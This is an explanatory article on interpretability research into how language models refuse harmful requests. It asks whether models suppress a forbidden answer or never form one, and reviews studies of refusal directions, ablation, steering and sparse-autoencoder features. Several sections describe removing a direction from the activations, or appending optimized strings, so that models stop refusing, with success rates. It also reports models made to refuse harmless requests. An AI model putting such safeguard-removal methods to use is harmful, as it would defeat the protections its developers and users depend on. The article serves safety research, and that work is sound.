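# Do language models never consider forbidden actions, or consider and suppress them?

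## What the question asks, and how a model's inside can be examined

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline requests for help with serious harm. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the request and the reply. One of its open questions is whether a model that declines a request has first worked out the forbidden answer. Psychologists and philosophers similarly ask whether people who behave morally have resisted an immoral option or never had it in mind.

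Suppose someone asks two models for step-by-step instructions for stealing a neighbour's identity, and both refuse. In the first model, the request leads directly to the refusal, without the model forming anything like the instructions. In the second, part of the processing assembles an answer, such as which documents to take and which accounts to open, and another part then overrides it, producing the refusal.

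The model that never assembled the instructions is a case of early filtering, which excludes the forbidden option before that option competes to determine what the model does. The model that assembled and overrode them is a case of late vetoing, in which the forbidden option forms and competes before a separate process blocks it. The difference matters in practice because, if the block in a late-vetoing model fails, an answer has already formed.

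The two replies are identical, so an observer cannot use them to tell which model is which. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the general point with a driver called Maha, who is asked to collect her children from school on a route she has never driven. If she arrives home with the children, her arrival doesn't show whether she used a map, tried every road in turn, or took every right turn out of habit. Failing to arrive would show just as little, because she could have a perfect map and find every road closed for construction. Similarly, when a model refuses to give instructions, an observer can't tell from the refusal whether it had any.

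Collecting more replies does not solve this problem, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. If a user disguises the request as a scene in a crime novel, the model may well give the instructions. That proves the model can write them, but not that it had begun to write them when it refused earlier.

### From request to reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred rounds. The processing at an early token can carry information about words that will come much later, but the model does not store a finished reply in advance.

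Each round passes through a stack of layers; Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, has 40. Every token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to the list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the two contributions that a layer makes. Attention brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what the list already holds. A token's activation at a given layer is the list as it stands at that point:

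activation after layer *n* = starting list + everything that attention and the MLPs have added in layers 1 to *n*

After the last layer, a final step converts the list at the most recent token into a score for each vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this list, a running total, as a channel that every layer can read from and add to. Late vetoing is therefore mechanically possible, because a late layer can outweigh what an earlier layer contributed. Traces of earlier work can also stay in the total without affecting the output.

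Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives in a way that its training text makes likely, so it may answer a question about identity theft. Alignment training then adjusts the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. It also teaches the model a fixed format in which special marker tokens surround the user's message. A few of these markers fall between the end of the request and the start of the reply. At those tokens the model has read the whole request but written nothing, so Arditi and colleagues look there for the processing that shapes the response.

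Alignment training therefore usually starts with a model that can already produce a good deal of harmful text. Training might change the model so that harmful requests no longer trigger the process that produces this text, or it might leave that process in place and add something that overrides it. Training that scores only the replies rewards both outcomes equally, so developers can't tell from the training method which one they got.

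### Layer depth and token time

In a language model, "early" and "late" can refer to layer depth or token time. Layer depth is the order of the layers that process a single token. Token time is the order of the tokens as the model reads the request and then writes the reply.

A refusal can come early in token time and late in layer depth, or the reverse. When a reply opens with "I can't help", the refusal comes as early in token time as it can, but it may still form late in layer depth. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Who's asking?* that harmful information is often still readable at earlier layers of a model whose reply is a refusal, and they infer that the safeguards act at later layers. The reverse is possible in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can write three hundred tokens about how the theft would go and then say that it will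 not help. That refusal is late in token time, but at the token where it begins, it could form within the first few layers, because attention gives those layers access to everything the model has already written.

A claim of early filtering or late vetoing is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the order is across tokens or across layers. On a single request, a model may never write a harmful word and still override a harmful continuation between one layer and the next. The available methods are also much better suited to studying order across layers. Most techniques for tracing a model's computation, as Barez and colleagues note, explain how it produces one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

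### Three things that "represented" can mean

The claim that a harmful option "is represented" in a model that refused may mean that the model recognized the request as harmful. Its activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones, and the difference influences the reply. Recognition doesn't require the model to form an answer to the request, just as a spam filter can flag a message without drafting a response.

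The claim may instead be that information for the answer can be read from the activations. Activations contain much more information than the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists things that earlier researchers recovered from activations, including factual associations and the correct answer to a question that the model had answered wrongly. A model that can explain how banks verify their customers has learned facts that would help an identity thief, and a question about identity theft is likely to bring some of those facts into its activations, whatever the model then does with them.

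Or the claim may be that the answer is a live candidate, meaning an option that the model represents at that moment and that competes to determine the output. Recognition and readable information can each occur with either early filtering or late vetoing, which differ only in whether there is a live candidate.

Yetman's account of representation helps distinguish information that can be read from a model's activations from information the model uses. He argues that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour that relates to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating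 with the map behaves in ways that depend on the streets but not on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. A harmful answer that a researcher can read from a refusing model's activations might likewise be information that the model does not use.

Even these conditions are not enough for a live candidate. Facts about bank security could help cause the refusal, for instance by marking the request as one about fraud, while no set of instructions competes for the output. The final step of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so a compliant opening such as "Sure" always has some chance of coming next. If that counted as competing, every refusal would be a late veto, and so would every reply to a harmless question. A more useful standard requires a state that is present when nobody has interfered with the model, is specific to the forbidden answer, and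 pushes the output towards that answer strongly enough that something else has to outweigh the push.

The "option" could mean either complying with the request or giving specific instructions for the theft. Because the model writes one token at a time, complying may be a candidate at the start of the reply before the model has worked out any details. An experiment that finds one of these options in the model has therefore not necessarily found the other.

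### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect activations for examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, fit the probe to them, and test whether it predicts the labels of new examples. If it does, the activations contain information about the property, though later layers may never use it.

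A probe can also succeed without finding the property its makers had in mind. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements in the activations of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model. The probes did well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements, where accuracy fell steeply and for some probes dropped below chance. They had apparently learned something that went along with truth in the training examples. A more powerful probe is also more likely to compute the property itself from other information in the activations. This is a serious problem for studying refusals, because the activations contain the request, and a strong enough probe might work out the harmful answer from the request alone. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can do little computing of their own, and compare them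 with probes trained on random labels.

A probe that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Yetman compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but we learn little about the adult if the child fails. He grants that if every well-chosen probe failed, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The logit lens is a closely related method that does not need to be trained. It applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would favour if processing stopped there. Like a probe, it reads out information without testing what that information does.

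Ablation removes a component of a model to see what changes. The component may be an entire part of a layer or a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. To ablate a direction *r* of length one, researchers replace each activation *x* with *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*, which removes the part of *x* that lies along *r*. If a behaviour disappears, the model needed the component for it, at least in that setting. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the component, because other pathways can carry the same information. Ablation can also remove unrelated concepts. Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal in a range of chat models by ablating one direction in each, but Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be all of how a model represents refusal.

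Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to see what behaviour it causes. The new activation is *x* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets its strength. Researchers often obtain *v* by subtracting the average activation for one kind of example from the average for another. A reliable change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses it without steering. Adding *v* may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour by a path the model does not normally use, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may not work on another.

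Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into features they can interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from many directions, called features, under a constraint that keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Unlike a probe, this method can find concepts nobody thought to look for. An active feature, like a successful probe, is evidence that a concept is present in the activations, but only an intervention on the feature can show that the model uses it.

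Inactive features are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a general feature for words that start with S stays off at the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. A feature for fraud could stay off in the same way even when the concept is present. The features also depend on chance, and when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of them come out the same.

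### What each tool would show

The limits of the tools matter most where early filtering and late vetoing predict the same observation. The easiest case to misread is an ablation that disables refusal, after which the model writes instructions for identity theft. Late vetoing predicts this because the ablation removes the block on an answer the model had already formed. Early filtering also predicts it, because without the filter the model treats the request like any other and composes an answer it had not begun before. The experiment shows that the model can write the answer and that the ablated component was preventing it, but not whether the model forms the answer before refusing when the component is intact.

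To find that out, researchers have to look for the answer in the undisturbed run, which ended in a refusal, and then intervene on whatever they find. The table shows what each account predicts if the tool works as intended.

| Test on a model that refuses | Early filtering predicts | Late vetoing predicts | Same or different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reply | A refusal | A refusal | Same |
| Probe for the harmfulness of the request | Usually succeeds, since the filter has to respond to something | Usually succeeds | Same |
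| Probe for facts that would go into the answer | May succeed | May succeed | Same |
| Probe for the specific answer in the undisturbed run | Does no better than a guess from the request | Succeeds at some point before the block | Different, though the information could be present and idle |
| Ablate the refusal mechanism | The harmful answer appears, newly composed | The harmful answer appears, no longer blocked | Same |
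| Look for the same trace of the answer before and after that ablation | Only after | Before and after | Different |
| Ablate the trace of the answer and leave the refusal mechanism alone | No effect, since there is no candidate to remove | Refusal becomes more certain, or weakens if the block was a response to the answer | Different, but a null result settles little |
| Steer strongly away from refusal | The harmful answer appears | The harmful answer appears | Same |
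| Steer slightly towards the harmful answer | Little effect | The reply may tip over | Different only in degree |
| Inspect sparse autoencoder features | Features for harm and refusal are active, features for the answer are silent | Features for the answer are active before the block takes effect | Different, but a silent feature may be a gap in the decomposition |

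## One internal direction that controls whether a model refuses

In the best-known experiment on refusal, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly published chat models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In every model they found a single internal direction whose removal led the model to answer harmful requests and whose addition led it to refuse harmless ones.

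### How the direction is found

The method, called difference-in-means, compares a model's activations on two kinds of request. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for phishing ideas, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They ran each model on all of them and recorded the activations at the marker tokens that follow the request. For every layer and every marker, they then averaged the activations within each group and subtracted:

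*r* = average harmful activation − average harmless activation

As a made-up example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. (Real activations have many more, such as 5,120 in one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.) Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is *r* = (3, 4). The length of *r* is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing *r* by 5 gives a direction of length one, *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

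Suppose a new prompt has the activation (5, 5). Its projection on *u*, which measures how far it lies along the direction, is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The harmful average has a projection of 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8, so on this measure the new prompt resembles the harmful ones. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from the activation and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. To raise a harmless prompt's projection, researchers add *r*. This changes the activation (1, 3) to (4, 7), for example, and raises its projection from 3 to 8.

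Averaging cancels much of what varies within each group and keeps what differs between them. The harmful prompts cover different subjects from the harmless ones and describe dangerous things, so the difference between the groups need not be refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" is only a name for what the direction does, and that it might represent harm or danger. Other researchers have since reported a separate direction for harmfulness.

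The procedure yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and marker. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five markers, which makes 160 candidates. To choose among them, the researchers used 32 further prompts of each kind and a shortcut. Each model opens its refusals with the same few tokens (for Llama 3 it is "I", as in "I cannot"), so the probability of those tokens at the start of the reply is a quick estimate of the chance of refusal. They picked the candidate whose ablation lowered that estimate most on harmful prompts, provided that it met three conditions:

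- Adding it to harmless prompts had to make refusal more likely than not.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

The last condition is needed because, in the layers near the output, the method might find a direction that only makes the word "I" more likely. Removing that direction would stop the model from opening with "I cannot" without affecting whatever had led it to refuse.

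### Removing and adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen directions on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests covering subjects such as fraud, malware and harassment. They ablated each direction at every layer and token. They scored each reply on whether it contained a stock refusal phrase and, separately, on whether Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that detects harmful content, classified it as safe.

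Without ablation, the models refused nearly every request. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%. The second score is needed because a model can stop refusing without producing anything dangerous. When the researchers asked an ablated Gemma model how to make a bomb, it listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are ingredients for a bath bomb.

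They also tested the opposite by adding *r*, only at the layer it came from, while the models read and answered 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous", and called a list of present continuous verbs illegal and unethical. The effect varied in strength. On the prompts used for selection, the vector for Llama 3 70B made refusal only slightly more likely than not.

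The ablation was fairly specific. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one percentage point on average, but every ablated model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The researchers suggest that this is because its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. Ablated Llama 3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat it, so the ablation had not simply removed its ability to produce the words of a refusal. When the researchers asked the same ablated model which of five requests it would accept, it rejected the same three as the unmodified model, including one for a Molotov cocktail, although its reasons no longer made sense. The model could apparently still distinguish between requests, even though it no longer acted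 on the distinction.

In the Llama 2 models, at least, explicit instructions can still stop a harmful answer after this direction is removed, which limits the claim that refusal needs it. Arditi and colleagues tested the ablated models on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, with and without a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Ablated Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without this prompt and 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B hardly changed (74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it), and it stayed about as compliant when given Llama 2's prompt. The researchers do not explain why the model families differ.

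### Why the harmful answer may not have been there

The harmful text a model writes after any ablation that disables refusal shows only that the model could produce the answer. The model need not have prepared that answer internally each time it refused.

The experiment's design makes it even harder to infer that the compliant answer was already present in the model without the intervention. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the first layer onwards, on every token of the request and the reply, so the computation differs from an ordinary run from the start, not just in its last step. The removal also continues as the model generates the reply, for up to 512 tokens in these tests, so the fifth step of a set of instructions need not exist in any form when the model finishes reading the request.

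The experiment is more informative about token time. In all 13 models, the chosen vector comes from a marker that the model reads before it writes anything. In nine of them it is the last marker. In the two Llama 3 models it is the marker that closes the user's message, which is followed by four more before the reply. Adding or removing this vector changes the reply from its first word, so the block precedes any harmful text in token time.

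The order in which refusal and a possible answer develop across the layers is still unclear. The chosen vectors range from a quarter of the way up the stack (Llama 2 70B) to three-quarters (Qwen 72B), but these positions are poor evidence of how early refusal is settled, because the selection rule excluded the last fifth of the layers and favored the strongest effect rather than the earliest appearance. Even if a refusal signal appears in a low layer, an answer could still form alongside it and be overridden in a higher layer.

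A smaller experiment by Arditi and colleagues gives some indication of what the signal responds to. In Qwen 1.8B, they identified the eight attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token. These heads normally drew their information from the user's instruction. When the researchers appended a string of near-gibberish that they had optimized to defeat refusal, the heads shifted their attention to the string, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests.

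This suggests that the model refuses because of the request's content, as a filter would. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and one string. Also, by the middle layers, the activations at the request's tokens may include associations that would contribute to an answer, so a mechanism that responded to a draft answer could draw on the same tokens.

The direction also seems to exist before a model is trained to refuse. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with the base models they came from. In both versions, harmful prompts aligned strongly with the refusal direction and harmless prompts did not. The researchers conclude that alignment training connected an existing representation to refusal. The training did not remove the ability to write harmful text, which other experiments trace to a separate mechanism.

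### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues attribute refusal to a single direction in their paper's title, but their method could return only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for others. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method also used to train the models, towards three goals. Ablating the vector should make the model give a harmful answer, adding it should make the model refuse a harmless request, and ablating it on harmless requests should leave the replies unchanged.

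They applied the method to seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The vectors they found worked about as well as difference-in-means. On JailbreakBench, ablation succeeded for 80.3% of requests in Llama 3 8B, against 79.7% with the older method. The new vectors also had fewer side effects, with a loss on TruthfulQA that was 40% smaller on average. So the difference-in-means vector is one of several effective choices, and some of the others do less damage to the model's other abilities.

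Wollschläger and colleagues next searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Two arrows at right angles, together with every arrow between them, form a two-dimensional cone, and more perpendicular arrows give cones of higher dimension. They optimized the edges of each cone, drew 256 directions at random from its interior, and ablated each one to see whether that disabled refusal. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Quality fell as dimensions increased, with more of the sampled directions having little effect, and it fell faster in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the gains stopped at four dimensions.

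Removing one direction from an activation leaves perpendicular directions in that activation unchanged, but it can change them in later layers, which compute new values from what remains. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the other expressed just as strongly in the activations at every layer. Several refusal directions come close. Each has a weaker effect than the difference-in-means direction when ablated alone, but their effects add up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together disabled refusal more often than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. The researchers take this as evidence that several distinct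 mechanisms drive refusal.

That conclusion is plausible but depends on how the search worked. The researchers acknowledge that they optimized every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. They were therefore searching for other ways to produce behaviour that the first direction already produced. An optimizer might also find directions that the model never uses on its own. To test this, they optimized strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B when added to a harmful request. The strings suppressed it considerably, and the model gave a harmful answer 36% of the time, so text alone can at least affect that direction.

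None of this supports late vetoing. The search selects directions whose removal makes the model write a harmful answer, which again tests whether the answer is available to the model. If a model has five such directions, each could be a filter that keeps it from considering the answer or a veto that suppresses the answer afterwards.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm, for example because they lack information, can't do what the user asks, or have been mistaken for a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-means to compute a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests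 beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

The directions were distinct. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for identical and 0 for perpendicular. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92. Many other pairs were around 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were nearly perpendicular (−0.06). When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from fresh samples of the same kind of request, the similarity was usually above 0.95, so the differences between kinds are too large for sampling to explain.

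Steering with any of these directions had much the same effect. In Gemma, strong steering along any of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts in a test set and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Results were similar in Llama and Qwen, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in both. Steering strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything will hide differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues, who describe steering as a single control knob, also tried weaker settings. They found broadly the same trade-off, in which refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together.

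The choice of direction did change the wording of the refusals. With the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, all of Gemma's refusals of a sample of harmful prompts cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals claimed not to understand the question. With the direction for help with crimes, 88% cited safety or ethics. The wording matched the direction less closely in the other two models, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as a person mostly produced refusals that cited harm.

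Ablation gave a different picture from steering. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and counted how many harmful prompts from a common pool the models stopped refusing. They compared these results with a mixed direction that they had computed from samples of all 11 kinds:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
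| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

These low figures for single directions contrast with the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Arditi and colleagues searched every layer and marker for the most effective direction, whereas Joad and colleagues computed theirs at a fixed place in each model.

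To explain why steering along different directions has similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that activate more often when a model refuses than when it complies. A small core of these features recurred across the kinds of refusal. Many more appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as features tied to legal disclaimers or "I don't understand" replies. Steering with an average of the refusal features reproduced the control-knob effect in Gemma and Llama, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of the shared core and some specialized features, and steering along any of them strengthens the core.

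The shared core bears on whether models filter out forbidden answers early or veto them late, although Joad and colleagues don't discuss that question. If someone asks for help with "the attached form" and has attached nothing, the model has no forbidden answer to suppress. If the same core takes part in declining both that request and one about identity theft, its general function is more likely to be something like "do not comply" than "block this particular answer". That would weaken the view that the refusal direction exists to hold back a harmful text. The model could still be holding back a text, since it can invent the contents of a missing form, and a core with a general function may still act on a specific answer when there is one.

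### What "mediated by a single direction" still means

A direction mediates refusal if the request influences the reply through it. After this later work, the claim of Arditi and colleagues holds up as a claim about control. In each chat model they tested, a simple intervention along one direction in activation space mostly stops the model from refusing harmful requests, or makes it refuse harmless ones. They called their work an existence proof. The word "single" describes how little an intervention needs to change, but it is misleading as a count of the directions that would work or the reasons models refuse.

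The claim is also limited to the models tested in the three studies, all of which are openly published, date from 2025 or earlier, and have at most 72 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues warn that larger models may have more redundant mechanisms, in which the directions they found to act together could act separately.

Evidence that a direction mediates refusal also doesn't show whether the model never considers the harmful answer or considers it and suppresses it. Either process could run through one direction, a cone of directions, or a core of shared features.

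## Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse as separate steps

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the refusal direction represents refusal or harm. Researchers can distinguish the two by studying requests that a model handles wrongly, such as a harmless question it refuses because of an alarming word, or a harmful one it answers although its developers wanted it to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied such mistakes in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last marker before the reply. They concluded that activations at the end of the instruction mainly encode whether the request is harmful, while those at the last marker mainly encode whether the model will refuse it.

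### Sorting the mistakes

At every layer, Zhao and colleagues computed two averages, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored further requests by how much closer the activation *h* lay to the first average than to the second:

*s* = cos(*h*, refused harmful average) − cos(*h*, answered harmless average)

A positive score groups a request with the harmful requests that the model refused. A harmless request that the model refused should score below zero if the activations encode harmfulness and above zero if they encode refusal.

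The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money". Harmful requests that the models answered were harder to find because the models refused almost every request in two standard collections, so the researchers added Sorry-Bench, a broader set covering 44 kinds of unsafe request.

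At the last token of the instruction, both kinds of mistake fell mainly on the side that matched their harmfulness, in all three models and across the layers. At the last marker, they fell on the side that matched the model's behaviour. This second pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. These results are averages over many requests, and Zhao and colleagues grant that the groups probably overlap. They also tried the tokens just before the end of the instruction and the other markers, but only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

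When Zhao and colleagues deleted the markers after the instruction, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused fell from 96% to 58.9%, with smaller drops in the other two models. This seemed to show that refusal does not form until the model reads the markers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated the experiment on 18 models and found another explanation. Without the markers, a model has no signal that its turn to reply has come, and many replies become incoherent, but compliance did not rise. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests that counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, while the share of those in which the model really complied fell from 88% to 10%.

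This also weakens part of the sorting result. Zhao and colleagues used runs without the markers to find harmful requests that a model "accepted" at the instruction token. Some of these may be ordinary harmful requests that received a garbled reply, which would explain why they were grouped with the other harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues kept the markers in place throughout their experiments and still found that the two tokens encode different things, so this difference does not depend on the flawed labels.

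### The reply inversion test

To find out whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction in the same way at the last marker. Adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse. Llama 3 refused 94% of the requests with the harmfulness direction at layer 9 and all of them with the refusal direction at layer 11, the most effective layer for each. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. The two directions barely align, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2.

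Both directions produce refusals, so ordinary requests can't show whether they do so in different ways. The researchers therefore built the reply inversion task. After a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

| Request | Steering | Reply |
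|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction leads to "I can't help" in an ordinary chat and to "Certainly" here. If it only made negative openings more likely, it would not lead to "Certainly". The simplest explanation is that the direction changes how the model classifies the request, and the model then replies as the prompt instructs.

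Steering towards the refusal direction, by contrast, favours a negative opening in both settings. Steering away from it tends to turn "No" into "Certainly" for harmless requests, as it would if steering only made the model more inclined to open with an agreeable word. If the direction carried the classification of harm, steering away from it should make a harmless request look even safer, and "No" should become more certain.

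The two directions are harder to compare than the table suggests, because Zhao and colleagues applied them to different tokens. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every token of the prompt, including the question and the markers. It could then act directly on the reply in a way that the harmfulness direction could not. The refusal direction's weak effect on the earlier tokens fits the idea that refusal takes shape only after the model has read the request, but the researchers did not apply both directions at the same place with comparable strength. They also had to reword the question for different models, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They report consistent results for Llama 3.

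Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions in Qwen2 for each category in a set of harmful requests. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. In the inversion task, they then steered requests from that category away from harmfulness. The model answered "No" 100% of the time when they used the category's own direction, 32% with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% with an average over all categories. The model seems to represent particular kinds of harm, which then lead to much the same refusal.

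### From harm features to refusal features

A direction computed from averages can blend many concepts, so several groups have used sparse autoencoders to break the process into smaller parts. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier finding that features for harmful concepts directly contribute to activation along the refusal direction.

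That finding came from an exploratory analysis of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers calculated the gradient of the model's projection on the refusal direction at layer 15 with respect to its activations at layer 5, which shows what small change at layer 5 would raise the projection most. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that pointed the same way. One of their three test prompts was a question about how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, which the model normally answers. Steering towards a feature for infectious disease made it refuse and warn of a potentially dangerous pathogen. Adding a feature for sexual content made it refuse a prompt about hugging someone. The researchers steered only the prompt tokens, so the features did not directly produce the refusals. They had chosen all three prompts to lie near the border between refusal and compliance. The analysis shows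 that specific concepts of harm can activate the refusal direction, but not how often refusals arise this way.

Yeo and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they selected the 10 features that aligned best with the refusal direction, which they took from layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a first word that signals refusal and kept the 20 with the largest effect. They did this separately for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in all seven sets of 20.

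Intervening on the shared features disabled refusal far more reliably than intervening on the others, which had little effect by themselves in Llama. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the shared features as refusal features and the rest as harm features. When they reversed the activations of the harm features, the activation of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, measured at the markers after the request, where refusal features are most active. Reversing random sets of features 100 times larger reduced refusal-feature activation by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would open with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, and by no more than 0.06 with the random sets.

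The result supports the idea that recognizing a specific harm activates a small group of refusal features. Its main weakness is that the researchers label a feature "harm" because it is missing from the set for at least one category, without verifying what it represents. All the candidates were also chosen from features that resembled the refusal direction, so the method would miss any concept of harm that points in a different direction. Reversing a feature is a harsher intervention than switching it off, because it pushes the activations into a state that the model would not normally reach.

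Evidence from a commercial model is thinner. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another on the way to an output, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yeo and colleagues regard their own observation that refusal features peak at the markers as analogous to what Lindsey and colleagues found. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) are more reserved in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a study of refusal. They point out that Lindsey and colleagues investigated refusal on a single jailbreak prompt (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) and did not reach a definitive explanation.

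### Backup features

Prakash and colleagues examined whether refusal depends on a fixed set of features, again in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. Like Yeo and colleagues, they started from features aligned with the refusal direction, which was most effective at layer 16 in Gemma and layer 13 in Llama. They then discarded features whose removal made little difference to the probability that the response began with "I".

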